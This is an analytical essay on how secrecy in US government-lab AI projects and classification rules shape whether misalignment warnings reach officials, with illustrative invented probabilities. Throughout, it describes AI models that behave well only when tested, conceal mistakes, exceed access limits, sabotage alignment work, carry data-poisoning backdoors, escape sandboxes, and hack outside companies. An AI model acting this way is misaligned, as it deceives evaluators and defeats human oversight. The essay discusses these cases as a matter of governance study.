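# Secrecy in government–lab AI partnerships and the fate of misalignment warnings

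## What classification does to a warning

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They do some of their work for the US government, and part of that work is secret. They also test their models for misalignment, meaning aims or actions that the developers did not intend. A misalignment warning is evidence of such behavior reported by someone who has seen it, for instance evidence that a model deceived its testers or escaped from limits set on it. This evidence is seldom conclusive on its own. It usually consists of test results or logs that a skilled person has to interpret, and other people have to believe that person before anyone acts.

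Classification legally restricts government information to authorized people, with penalties for disclosure. When someone in a classified project has evidence for a warning, classification limits whom they may tell. The president, cabinet members and agency heads could halt or change the project, but few of them will look at a test log, so they depend on a chain of other people to inform them. Much of the worry about secret AI projects concerns whether warnings would reach these senior officials, and whether Congress and the public would ever hear of them.

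### An imagined case

Suppose a frontier lab is adapting a model for a defense agency, and an engineer with a security clearance tests it. The model follows its instructions in the usual safety tests. When she disguises the tests as ordinary work, it conceals its mistakes and ignores limits on what it may access. She concludes that the model behaves well only when it detects a test. If she is right, the lab's good safety results are poor evidence of how the model will act in use.

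Her position resembles a scenario that *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses to examine how the federal government would detect threats from AI. In the scenario, a company's model can tell when someone is evaluating it, and the evaluators doubt that they could catch it lying. Some employees at the company are worried, but even before any secrecy rule applies, they do not know whom in government to contact or when anyone would take them seriously.

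The imagined engineer first reports to her team lead, who can rerun the tests and must decide whether she has found a real fault or a quirk of her method. If she persuades him, he tells the lab's managers, who have a delivery date to meet and may not all have access to the project. The managers inform the contract officer, the government official who administers the agreement and probably knows more about procurement than about machine learning. The contract officer briefs the head of the agency, probably from a summary of a summary. The agency head then decides what to raise with the White House.

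This route does not include Congress. A committee would have to suspect something and ask the agency or the company about it. Since 16 November 2026, agency employees have needed White House approval before agreeing to testify. Companies used to be easier to question because private parties generally lack the constitutional privileges that the executive branch can invoke, as Just Security notes. That is now less certain. On 20 November, President Trump signed Executive Order 14438. According to CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House*, the order directs contractors to consult his administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Agencies must consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional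 Requests* (2026) notes that the order does not address existing whistleblower protections for contractors' employees.

The order covers only communications that officials have judged to be privileged, not all records of a contract, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* (2026). A Justice Department opinion of August 2026 extends the privilege to private advisers only for confidential communications that relate to presidential decisions and involve the president or his direct advisers. Under that test, the engineer's note to her team lead would be unlikely to qualify, but a letter about the same finding from the lab's chief executive to the president's staff might. A warning could therefore become harder for Congress to obtain as it reaches more senior people. The order also sets no deadline for the executive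 branch's review, so even a committee that asks exactly the right question may wait a long time for an answer.

Members of the public can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold classified ones. The exemption, reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Exemption 1*, covers only records that are "in fact properly classified". A requester can therefore dispute a record's classification, but only if she knows the record exists.

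### Who may hear it

Most of the classification rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It sets three levels based on the harm an official expects from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. When there is significant doubt, the official must choose the lower level or not classify at all.

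Only the president, the vice president and officials with written authority from them or from agency heads can make an original classification decision, so a lab employee cannot classify her own warning. If she believes it needs classification, she must protect it and promptly send it to an agency with the authority to decide. The agency has 30 days to do so, and she must treat the warning as a possible secret in the meantime.

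More often, no one makes a fresh decision. Agencies issue classification guides that list in advance which elements of a subject are secret, and anyone who writes about those elements copies the marking, a practice called derivative classification. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, the last usable government-wide counts are from 2017 and show 58,501 original decisions against 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 to one. If the guide for the engineer's project lists weaknesses of the model as Secret, her report is Secret as soon as she writes it, and no official has weighed how that affects the warning. Officials can also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts when the combination reveals something new, and a good misalignment report is often such a combination.

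Authors have some control over how much of a document is classified. Whenever practicable, they should put the secret parts in a separate addendum or write the document so that it can be classified at the lowest possible level. The engineer might be able to state her main conclusion on an unclassified page and keep the details of the system in an addendum. This depends largely on whether someone with authority agrees that the page reveals nothing classified.

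To read the classified version, a person needs a clearance, which is the government's revocable finding that she can be trusted with classified information. She must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that the executive branch has determined that her work requires this particular information. The need to know matters most for a technical warning. The lab's best expert on deceptive models may hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to see the engineer's results, because the expert works on something else and the lab cannot decide by itself that the expert needs them.

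Compartmented programs restrict access further. The Obama administration called them special access programs and allowed only a few officials, such as the secretaries of defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, to create them. These officials must first find that the ordinary rules are not enough. Each program's access list must be reasonably small. Agency heads must brief the national security advisor on these programs "upon request", so the advisor has to know that there is something to ask about. Even for the government's own secrecy inspectors, access may be limited to their director.

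Anyone who discloses classified information without authorization risks criminal, civil and administrative penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022). Under the 2009 order, the administrative penalties include suspension without pay, removal and loss of access, and they also apply to contractors. An engineer on a secret project who loses access probably can't continue the work. The whistleblower statutes separately govern what she may lawfully disclose. Officials further up the chain may face wider restrictions. CBS News' *Trump administration drafts NDA expanding federal secrecy rules* describes a 2026 draft nondisclosure agreement for federal employees that covers much more than classified material, though legal experts noted that whistleblower protections limit such agreements.

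Under the one emergency exception, an agency head or a designee may disclose classified information to people not otherwise eligible to receive it, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. An agency could use this power to bring in an outside expert on short notice. But the engineer cannot invoke it, and the official who can must already take the warning seriously.

### The rule against hiding mistakes

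Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". It also forbids classification to restrain competition or delay the release of information that needs no protection. An official who marks the engineer's report Secret because it would make the program look badly run breaks this rule. The order provides for sanctions against people who classify improperly as well as people who leak.

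The rule was very probably still in force in December 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that supervises classification, treated Executive Order 13526 as the governing text in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, which ISOO's director published in August 2026. No replacement had come to light by late November.

The rule against classifying information to spare an agency embarrassment is weak because it depends on the official's purpose. If the official believes the report would also show an adversary how to manipulate the model, there is a permitted reason to classify it, and sparing the agency embarrassment is a side effect. An outsider would find it hard to tell which motive prevailed.

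People who lawfully hold the information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge a marking they think improper, without retribution, and they can appeal to an interagency panel, but delay is a problem. According to ISOO, the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed its own time limits. That figure includes both challenges from insiders and requests from the public, so it does not show how long the engineer would wait. A successful challenge would remove the marking but would not oblige anyone to act on the warning.

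### Four degrees of partnership

How far these rules reach depends on how closely a lab works with the government.

Under a testing agreement, a lab lets government staff examine its model but otherwise works as before. The framework in President Trump's AI order of June 2026 is roughly of this kind. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes it as voluntary for the labs, though it relies on a classified benchmark. If the engineer makes her discovery in the lab's own research, she is bound by commercial secrecy, in which a company conceals information for business or legal reasons and enforces this by contract. The government's testers may know things about the model that they cannot tell her.

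Under a defense contract, a lab supplies models or services to the military, and some of its staff need clearances. The same fault may then appear both in the lab's own tests and on a classified network. An engineer could discuss the test results with any colleague, but could discuss the fault's appearance on the classified network with almost none of them.

The imagined engineer works on a cleared project inside a company, where a closed team builds or adapts a model for the government and the work itself is secret. Her employer may have a capable safety team that has no access to the project.

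In a nationalized project, the government owns or directs the development of the model. The usual comparison is the wartime atomic bomb project. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that physicists had begun to withhold results voluntarily before the government supplied the infrastructure and made the secrecy institutional. Nationalization may shorten a warning's path to the top by removing company management from the chain, but it also leaves no independent company that holds the evidence and might press the concern.

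### How a warning weakens

A warning can be lost or delayed even if no one forbids it. A team lead might decide that the disguised tests were flawed and file the report away, so the warning never arrives. Or an agency might take its 30 days to decide on a marking, and management might then need weeks to find someone cleared to receive the warning, while the model goes into use.

Distortion means that the warning arrives changed. "The model behaves well only when it detects a test" may turn into "the model shows some sensitivity to test conditions", which is not quite false but would not worry an agency head. Narrowed review means that too few experts check the warning. The engineer's report may reach the White House promptly and in her own words, but if only three people were allowed to examine the evidence, and two of them built the model, the president's staff have little basis for judging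 whether she is right. Narrowed review can also let a mistaken alarm stand.

Commercial secrecy can also produce all four of these failures, so the fair comparison for a classified project is an ordinary company with lawyers and competitors, not a laboratory that publishes everything.

Loss is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. The following figures are invented, and they do not estimate how any real office behaves. Suppose that the five people in the imagined chain (the team lead, a manager, the contract officer, the agency head and a White House aide) each pass on 80% of the true warnings they receive, and that each judges independently. The share that gets through is

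0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. Nobody in this chain is negligent, and two thirds of the true warnings still disappear.

Now add a second route of five different reviewers, for example through an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), with the same pass rates. A warning is lost only if both routes fail, so the share that arrives is

1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.55,

or about 55%. Other changes help about as much. A single route with three reviewers delivers 51%, and a single route of five who each pass on 90% delivers 59%.

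The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the later reviewers follow the team lead's judgment, a single chain delivers 80% of warnings instead of 33%, so a long chain is most dangerous when every reviewer feels obliged to decide afresh. Dependence between the two routes has the opposite effect. Reviewers who rely on the same summary or the same expert will tend to reject the same warnings, so the second route adds less than the formula predicts. The calculation also covers only warnings that someone has sent, which leaves out the employees in the scenario of Wasil and colleagues who never find out whom to contact. It also ignores false alarms, which are the reason for having reviewers.

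Control over the routes can matter more than their number. If the same official is the last reviewer on both routes and passes on 80% of warnings, like everyone else, about 52% still arrive, so sharing a reviewer does little harm by itself. But if that official can close the second route to any warning that failed on the first, the figure falls to 33%, the same as with a single route. An official who controls both routes and is determined to stop a particular warning can block it completely.

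## The case that secrecy would suppress warnings

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made the best-known case for the pessimistic view in the group's April 2025 piece *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he sees a good chance that someone will train one before the decade ends. He worries mostly about a company that keeps such a system secret and later brings in the White House. His argument does not depend on anything being formally classified.

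### A few dozen people

Kokotajlo guesses that labs already typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this delay because they would fear a public backlash, a harder race with competitors and a forced shutdown. They would also find secrecy easier than the leaders of earlier secret projects did, since AI systems would do much of the research and fewer employees would need to know about it.

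During those months only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest systems could do. A few dozen people would therefore be solely responsible for finding out whether the systems were misaligned. They would report to a similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials, who would decide which concerns to take seriously and which remedies were too burdensome.

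In one of Kokotajlo's examples, which is close to the imagined engineer's finding, a system might only be pretending to have the intended goals, and the group might reassure itself that the system had behaved well so far. In another, researchers propose a redesign that would probably let them monitor the system's high-level thoughts, but it would take time and money and produce a less powerful system. The group would have obvious reasons to say no, and nobody outside it would know there had been a choice. Kokotajlo compares such decisions with the Manhattan Project's debate about whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, but he expects them to involve fewer calculations and more speculation.

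He also explains why the company would tell the White House. A president who knew nothing might hear from a whistleblower and shut the project down. If the company had already briefed the president and asked for help keeping the technology from China, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would lack the expertise to judge the company's safety arguments and would hesitate to consult many outside experts, because each might leak.

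The prediction about the president is speculative. A president who knows about the project can also order tests that the company would rather avoid, and Kokotajlo gives no example of a president reacting as he describes. His point about experts is stronger, because the need-to-know rule already excludes qualified people who hold the right clearance.

Kokotajlo concludes that the most likely result is superhuman systems that are misaligned while the people in charge believe they are aligned. He gives rough probabilities for different kinds of misalignment, but he assigns half of the probability to two categories he never defines, so the numbers are of little use. He also says he is not confident in the argument as a whole.

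### Whether openness helps rivals

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, and the winner to be a developer who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. He changed his mind largely because he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, so announcing a milestone would make little difference. He also writes that he had not taken the concentration of power seriously enough. He now favors a compromise in which outsiders can examine a developer's safety arguments but terrorists cannot get the model itself.

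He expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project whether or not the American public does. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The Soviet espionage is well established, and Moynihan (1997), in *Chairman's Foreword*, his introduction to a federal commission's report on secrecy, notes that the first Soviet bomb was almost an exact copy of the American one. Publication could still do harm, since spies may get only part of the information and a published report reaches every rival at once.

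Several readers raised this problem in the comments under *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. One of them doubted that American AI companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If they don't, publishing internal results could greatly speed up a company's domestic rivals by pointing them to promising research and helping them attract investment. Another commenter answered that the right comparison is between a rule for all companies and no rule, and that the main question is whether companies would spend less on safety if their domestic competitors were closer behind. This commenter also thought that people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, but that without a credible source, everyone else can dismiss it as hype. A commenter later estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would on balance harm safety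 spending, but nobody offered data.

The objection is stronger for results about capabilities than for misalignment warnings. A company that learns a competitor's model hides its mistakes learns little about how to build a better model. Another commenter doubted that secrecy would conceal much, because anyone can guess what a leading lab is working on, such as longer tasks and better memory. That may be right about capabilities, but no outsider could guess that a particular model behaves well only when it detects a test.

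Some findings, however, describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The engineer's report might explain which clues the model uses to recognize a test, and an attacker could use that to get a harmful model past inspectors. It might also explain which access limits the model ignores, and an attacker could use that to misuse the model after the military has deployed it. Kokotajlo replies that safety arguments would not help China race faster and that project leaders will exaggerate the risks of openness. He may be right on both points, but attackers could still use the technical details. That is a good reason to withhold those details, at least until someone has fixed the fault. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the conclusion, and no reason to keep the report from officials who could halt the project.

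### The leaked memo in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and several co-authors also told a version of this story as fiction. *AI 2027*, published the same month as the essay, follows an invented company called OpenBrain. In May 2027, a Defense Department contract requires clearances for everyone who works on its models. Some employees who sympathize with AI safety are sidelined or fired for fear that they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only deployment outside the company, so the institute sees nothing. When the president wonders whether the AI systems are on America's side, the company assures him that they are extensively tested and fully obedient.

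In September the company's researchers learn of signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Adding random noise to copies of the model improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the unaltered model had been sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. The researchers circulate a memo, and the safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

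In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas. The government puts its own people on a committee that helps manage the company. The worried researchers brief this committee, and so do colleagues who think the evidence is inconclusive.

None of this is evidence about what would happen, and because Kokotajlo also wrote the essay, the scenario does not independently support the essay's view. It does make that view more precise. The memo quickly reaches OpenBrain's leaders, but secrecy keeps the warning from Congress and the public, and the authors do not describe the memo reaching the White House before the newspaper prints it. The leak does not settle the outcome, since the authors wrote two endings that diverge after it. In one, the race continues. In the other, as *What Happens When Superhuman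 AIs Compete for Control* (2026) summarizes it, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

### Why agencies hold on to secrets

Kokotajlo's project does not exist yet, but past government secrecy has been studied. In the 1990s Congress set up the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) describes secrecy as a form of regulation. People can read and challenge ordinary regulations, but they cannot know how far secrecy extends or what it covers. The commission warned that excessive secrecy leaves policymakers "not fully informed".

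In his foreword, Moynihan explains why this happens inside the government. An agency keeps a secret unless another agency offers something in return, perhaps a secret of its own. The government becomes a market in secrets, which works badly because nobody can determine what a secret is worth. Officials often gain power by withholding information, so they have little reason to share it.

Moynihan's main example is Venona, an Army project that decrypted Soviet messages about espionage in the United States. From 1948 the Army passed the results to the FBI, which kept most of them in its director's vault. The CIA did not learn of the project until 1952, four years after the Soviet Union had learned of it from an American cipher clerk. Moynihan says nobody informed President Truman. The official history he quotes concludes more cautiously that Truman either never received a briefing or did not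 grasp its significance.

Moynihan also describes a warning that did reach Truman's circle. In May 1946, J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, wrote to a confidant of the president about an enormous Soviet spy ring in Washington. His list included Alger Hiss, who later turned up under a cover name in the Venona messages. But the first name on it was Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, and Moynihan thinks this absurd accusation discredited the accurate ones. A skeptical reader outside the FBI might have removed the false accusations before Hoover sent the letter.

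The Moynihan Commission cited a 1970 Defense Science Board task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz, which found that classifying technical information "may easily do far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion and review". The commission added that some officials welcome insulation from outside scrutiny and may extend secrecy beyond what the law allows in order to get it.

One of Moynihan's cases makes openness look less effective as a remedy. In the spring of 1960 Lloyd Free, a social scientist at Princeton, surveyed a thousand Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. He published the results, and American agencies received them, but the government still launched the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, expecting it to set off a popular revolt. Moynihan suspects that the survey might have had more influence if the government had classified it, because officials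 who work with secrets easily dismiss whatever is not secret. They could dismiss an outside researcher's public warning about an AI model for the same reason.

The Moynihan Commission did not want to abolish secrecy. Its vice chairman, Combest, called the goals of protecting and reducing secrecy "divergent at best" in *Vice Chairman's Foreword*. The commission also credited secrecy with successes such as the reconnaissance aircraft that Lockheed's closed Skunk Works team developed quickly from the 1950s on. Small secret teams can do excellent engineering, but an aircraft's faults tend to show up when someone flies it, and Kokotajlo is most worried about faults that an AI system would try to conceal.

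The theory is old, but the system it describes has not changed much. Two decades later, a witness told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out, according to testimony published by Unredacted. The 9/11 Commission also criticized excessive compartmentalization between agencies, according to the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy*. The theory is limited here mainly because it draws mostly on intelligence and diplomacy. Venona was a secret about spies, and the Army and the FBI had reasons to guard it that may not apply to a fault in a model.

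### A warning that loses the argument

Officials may also hear a warning and go ahead anyway. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine a race between states to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing assume, then the race is also more dangerous. A system that could overwhelm any army would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. The system could only get so far ahead by improving extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and competition would draw resources away from that research. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

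Katzke and Futerman say that a race would force development to proceed quickly, in secret and without public input, but they raise this as a threat to democracy. Their paper is not about suppressed warnings, and they mention whistleblowing only as one way to verify a treaty. They also doubt that a state could hide such a project from its rivals, who could observe its data centers and energy use.

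One of their examples still helps to explain why a warning might fail. Suppose the US government believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligent system. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It will then accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% risk. If we extend the example, a warning that raised the first risk from 10% to 15% would not change the decision, even if it reached the president within the hour, because the risk would still be below 20%. But if a verified agreement with China, which Katzke and Futerman favor, reduced the second risk to 5%, even the original 10% would be reason enough to stop.

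### Too few people to give a warning

The pessimistic case is that secrecy blocks warnings and also leaves too few people to discover anything to warn about. Venona supports the first claim, since the Army and the FBI had the information and kept it from others. Kokotajlo's point about a few dozen researchers mainly supports the second. Both problems occur in *AI 2027*, because safety-minded employees lose their positions months before anyone writes the memo. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* added that a misaligned system would benefit from having few people study it, and might influence its overseers to keep the number small.

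Some invented figures show how the two problems interact. Suppose that 30 researchers examine a model with a hidden fault and that each independently has a 2% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

If any warning they raise must then pass through the earlier chain of five reviewers, which delivers 33% of true warnings, the chance that the White House learns of the fault is about 15%. A perfect chain would raise this to 45%. With the same flawed chain, employing 300 researchers would raise it only to 33%, assuming that the chain considers the fault once however many people report it. With both a perfect chain and 300 researchers, the warning would almost certainly arrive.

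Adding researchers helps only if they work differently. Three hundred people who run the same tests will miss the same faults, and a larger group will also raise more false alarms. But even a well-protected reporting channel can't help if nobody has found the fault.

When someone blocks a warning, a memo or a witness often survives that a historian may eventually find, but a fault that nobody was in a position to notice leaves no warning to find. An archive that contains no suppressed warnings is therefore weak evidence that a secret project was safe.

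## The case that a government project would get warnings to people who can act

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, shares Kokotajlo's doubts about the labs but thinks the government will have to take charge. His book-length *Situational Awareness* appeared on 4 June 2024, according to Kannegieter (2024), who thought its assumptions needed more scrutiny. In the chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He says little about misalignment warnings themselves, but his argument about who should be in command has clear implications for them.

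### Who would decide to stop

Aschenbrenner does not necessarily expect nationalization. The labs might work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner wants a government project partly for security. In Situational Awareness, he describes labs where thousands of people can see the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. If China stole a leading model, the American lead would vanish. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He also thinks only a government can vet employees intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking, and defend a data center against a foreign state. Secrecy would then make warnings more useful, because a project with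 a longer lead would have time to stop and investigate.

Aschenbrenner also objects to leaving the decision with chief executives, who face commercial pressure to keep going. He says the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. In his example, some alignment measurements look ambiguous, and the next generation of systems might go wrong. Someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He wants that person to answer to a chain of command constrained by laws, courts and the other checks that already govern the military.

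The example assumes that the warning has already arrived, which is the point in dispute. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, and says almost nobody has worked out how its checks and balances would function. His security plan could also make warnings rarer. It includes "rigid information siloing", and he estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough. Kokotajlo worries about a group of about that size. A project could restrict the training methods to those dozens and still show its test results to many more people, but Aschenbrenner does not propose this.

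The prediction is unresolved. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 the labs had not merged and the government had not used its emergency production powers for such a project, though some of the deadlines run to 2027 or later. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that the government could keep military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. Supporters of a takeover also include people with quite different politics, such as Ackerman (2026), who objects in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* to leaving what he calls a weapon of mass destruction to oligarchs.

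### What insiders told the Harris brothers

A more detailed version of the case comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded Gladstone AI, a small firm that briefs the government on AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. Most of the people quoted are anonymous, and the brothers redacted parts of the text, so outsiders cannot check much of it. People with grievances may also have been more eager to talk. The brothers do include some disagreement. For example, current OpenAI employees rejected a former colleague's harsh view of the company's board.

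Their most relevant finding is that some labs use their policy teams as a "smokescreen" to filter what the government learns. They heard this complaint from dozens of people, both officials who knew they were missing something and researchers whose labs would not let them share their concerns.

Harris and Harris want a project's oversight team to talk to its technical researchers directly and constantly. They propose a duty to report problems and protection for researchers whose assessments differ from their managers'. A former senior intelligence executive suggested to them that the project have an ombudsman for AI control. They want at least one full-time technical expert in that role, with some authority over development and deployment and direct access to the project's leaders.

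The imagined engineer's warning would then bypass the team lead, the lab's managers and the contract officer. If only the ombudsman and the head of the project had to pass it on, and each passed on 80% of true warnings, the rate invented earlier, 64% would get through instead of 33%.

These are only recommendations, and a real project might adopt none of them. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including some inside government, did not think the government would run such a project well from day to day. The brothers therefore suggest that the government oversee the project at a high level and closely monitor only security, control and the chain of command. Company managers would still run the engineer's daily work, so her direct channel to officials would matter even more.

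### Details that a lab cannot publish

A classified channel lets a lab share evidence that would be dangerous to publish. The engineer could give government specialists the exact clues the model uses to recognize a test, and they could try to reproduce her result. If her lab could only report the result publicly, it might leave those clues out, and readers would have to take its conclusion on trust.

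Warnings help only if the people who receive them can judge them. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the government started and oversaw the atomic bomb project and understood the science, and calls AI development the polar opposite. Harris and Harris expect genuine signs of lost control to be ambiguous and easy to dismiss, and they ask for leaders with enough technical knowledge to resist convenient explanations.

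*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a finding from the Harris brothers' earlier report for the State Department that a developer who knows a test's questions in advance can adjust a model to pass it. It is easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous behavior than to remove the behavior. An official who did not know this could receive a complete set of excellent test scores through a secure channel and conclude that the model was safe. The engineer's logs would help such an official only if someone on the staff could interpret them.

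### What intelligence could add

Intelligence agencies might know things that explain a lab's finding. A former Mossad officer told Harris and Harris that China or Russia could plant a backdoor in an American model by tampering with its training data. If the model then misbehaved, the lab might not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary training fault. An agency that knew of the tampering could tell the lab where to look.

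Intelligence could also show how much time the United States has. Harris and Harris argue that better knowledge of Chinese AI might give the country the option of not building superintelligence if it seemed uncontrollable. A president who knew the nearest rival was two years behind could take the engineer's warning more seriously than one who had to guess.

But in Aschenbrenner's example, the intelligence is news of Chinese progress, which makes a three-month delay look reckless. Few of the researchers who understand the model could question that news. The argument also assumes that the agencies would share what they know, but the Army and the FBI kept Venona from the CIA for years. Once officials combine the engineer's finding with secret intelligence, the result may be too highly classified for her to read, so she could not correct a misunderstanding of her work.

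### The power to order a halt

The best reason to want a government in charge is that it could, with the right legal authority, stop all American labs at once, while a lab that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors. Many insiders told Harris and Harris that they did not expect their own leaders to act on signs of deception, especially under pressure to release new capabilities. The brothers want a national project to be able to halt development if technical data indicate that control will be too difficult.

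A government project would still be competing with China. Harris and Harris make a substantial lead over China the project's top priority, and they report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. The officials in charge might therefore have nearly as strong a reason to continue as a chief executive. They would also have staked public money and their own reputations on the project.

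Aschenbrenner gives a historical reason for doubt. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, and the government formed a committee. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to fund his research. When the British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the American committee ignored their report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. The letter urged the government to start a project rather than stop one, but officials were slow to act even though the letter had a famous author and went to the president.

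Congress can also hear warnings without acting. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari asking how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies need to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulates the industry. Their warnings had reached her, but she could not pass a law alone.

Some more invented figures show how delivery, understanding and willingness interact. Suppose that a lab's chief executive hears 80% of true warnings, recognizes 70% of those as serious and halts work over 20% of the ones he recognizes. The share of true warnings that leads to a halt is

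0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.11.

Suppose that a president is much more willing to halt than the chief executive and would do so for 50% of the warnings he recognizes as serious, but hears only the 33% that survive five reviewers and recognizes only 40% of those as serious. The share of warnings that lead to a halt falls to about 7%. The ombudsman's shorter route delivers 64% of warnings and raises that share to 13%, slightly better than the private lab. If the president's advisers also understood the evidence as well as the chief executive does, it would reach 22%. Under these assumptions, the power to halt helps a good deal, but only if the project has also fixed its reporting chain. If the president were no more willing to halt than the chief executive, the share would be 9% even with both changes, slightly worse than the lab.

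### What commercial secrecy already hides

Defenders of a government project can also point out that private companies hide warnings now. The Harris brothers' earlier report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), concluded that competition was pushing labs to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security. It drew on thirteen months of consultations with more than 200 people. The State Department commissioned the report but did not endorse its views.

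Employees of some leading labs confided in the investigators. According to Perrigo, one worried that their lab could not contain an AGI that tried to escape, even though the lab thought AGI might arrive soon. An expert with direct knowledge of another unnamed lab's practices judged that the lab was gaming its safety tests. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the investigators had also learned of people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that his team had become a "de-facto clearing house" for such concerns. Many of the employees feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public.

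These concerns did reach the government, but slowly and through a contractor. The published excerpts protected the employees by naming neither them nor their companies, but this made the reports somewhat less useful because a reader could not have known which lab to ask about the concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies made a similar complaint in an open letter, Verma and Tiku reported in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists the loss of control of autonomous AI systems among the risks. Quartz quoted the signatories as saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". At OpenAI, employees who refused to sign such agreements could lose their equity. TechRepublic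 reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in May that he was embarrassed by this and would change it. All the current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously.

Kokotajlo signed it under his own name, so he is unlikely to dispute that companies suppress warnings. He objects that government secrecy could make things worse. Replacing commercial secrecy with classification helps only if the classified project gives people a better way to get warnings to someone in power.

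The evidence from 2024 is also dated, since labs published several accounts of misbehaving models in 2026. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 lab employees signed an open letter calling for slower development after OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July. Leading executives then made similar appeals, and the developers agreed at the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their labs. Commercial secrecy did not stop that warning, though an attack on other companies is much harder to hide than a fault in an internal test. Harris and Harris learned privately of one such test, in which a lab's leading model got much further in breaking out of a closed software environment than its researchers expected. They could not publish the lab's name or the details.

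### Whether there is anything to hide yet

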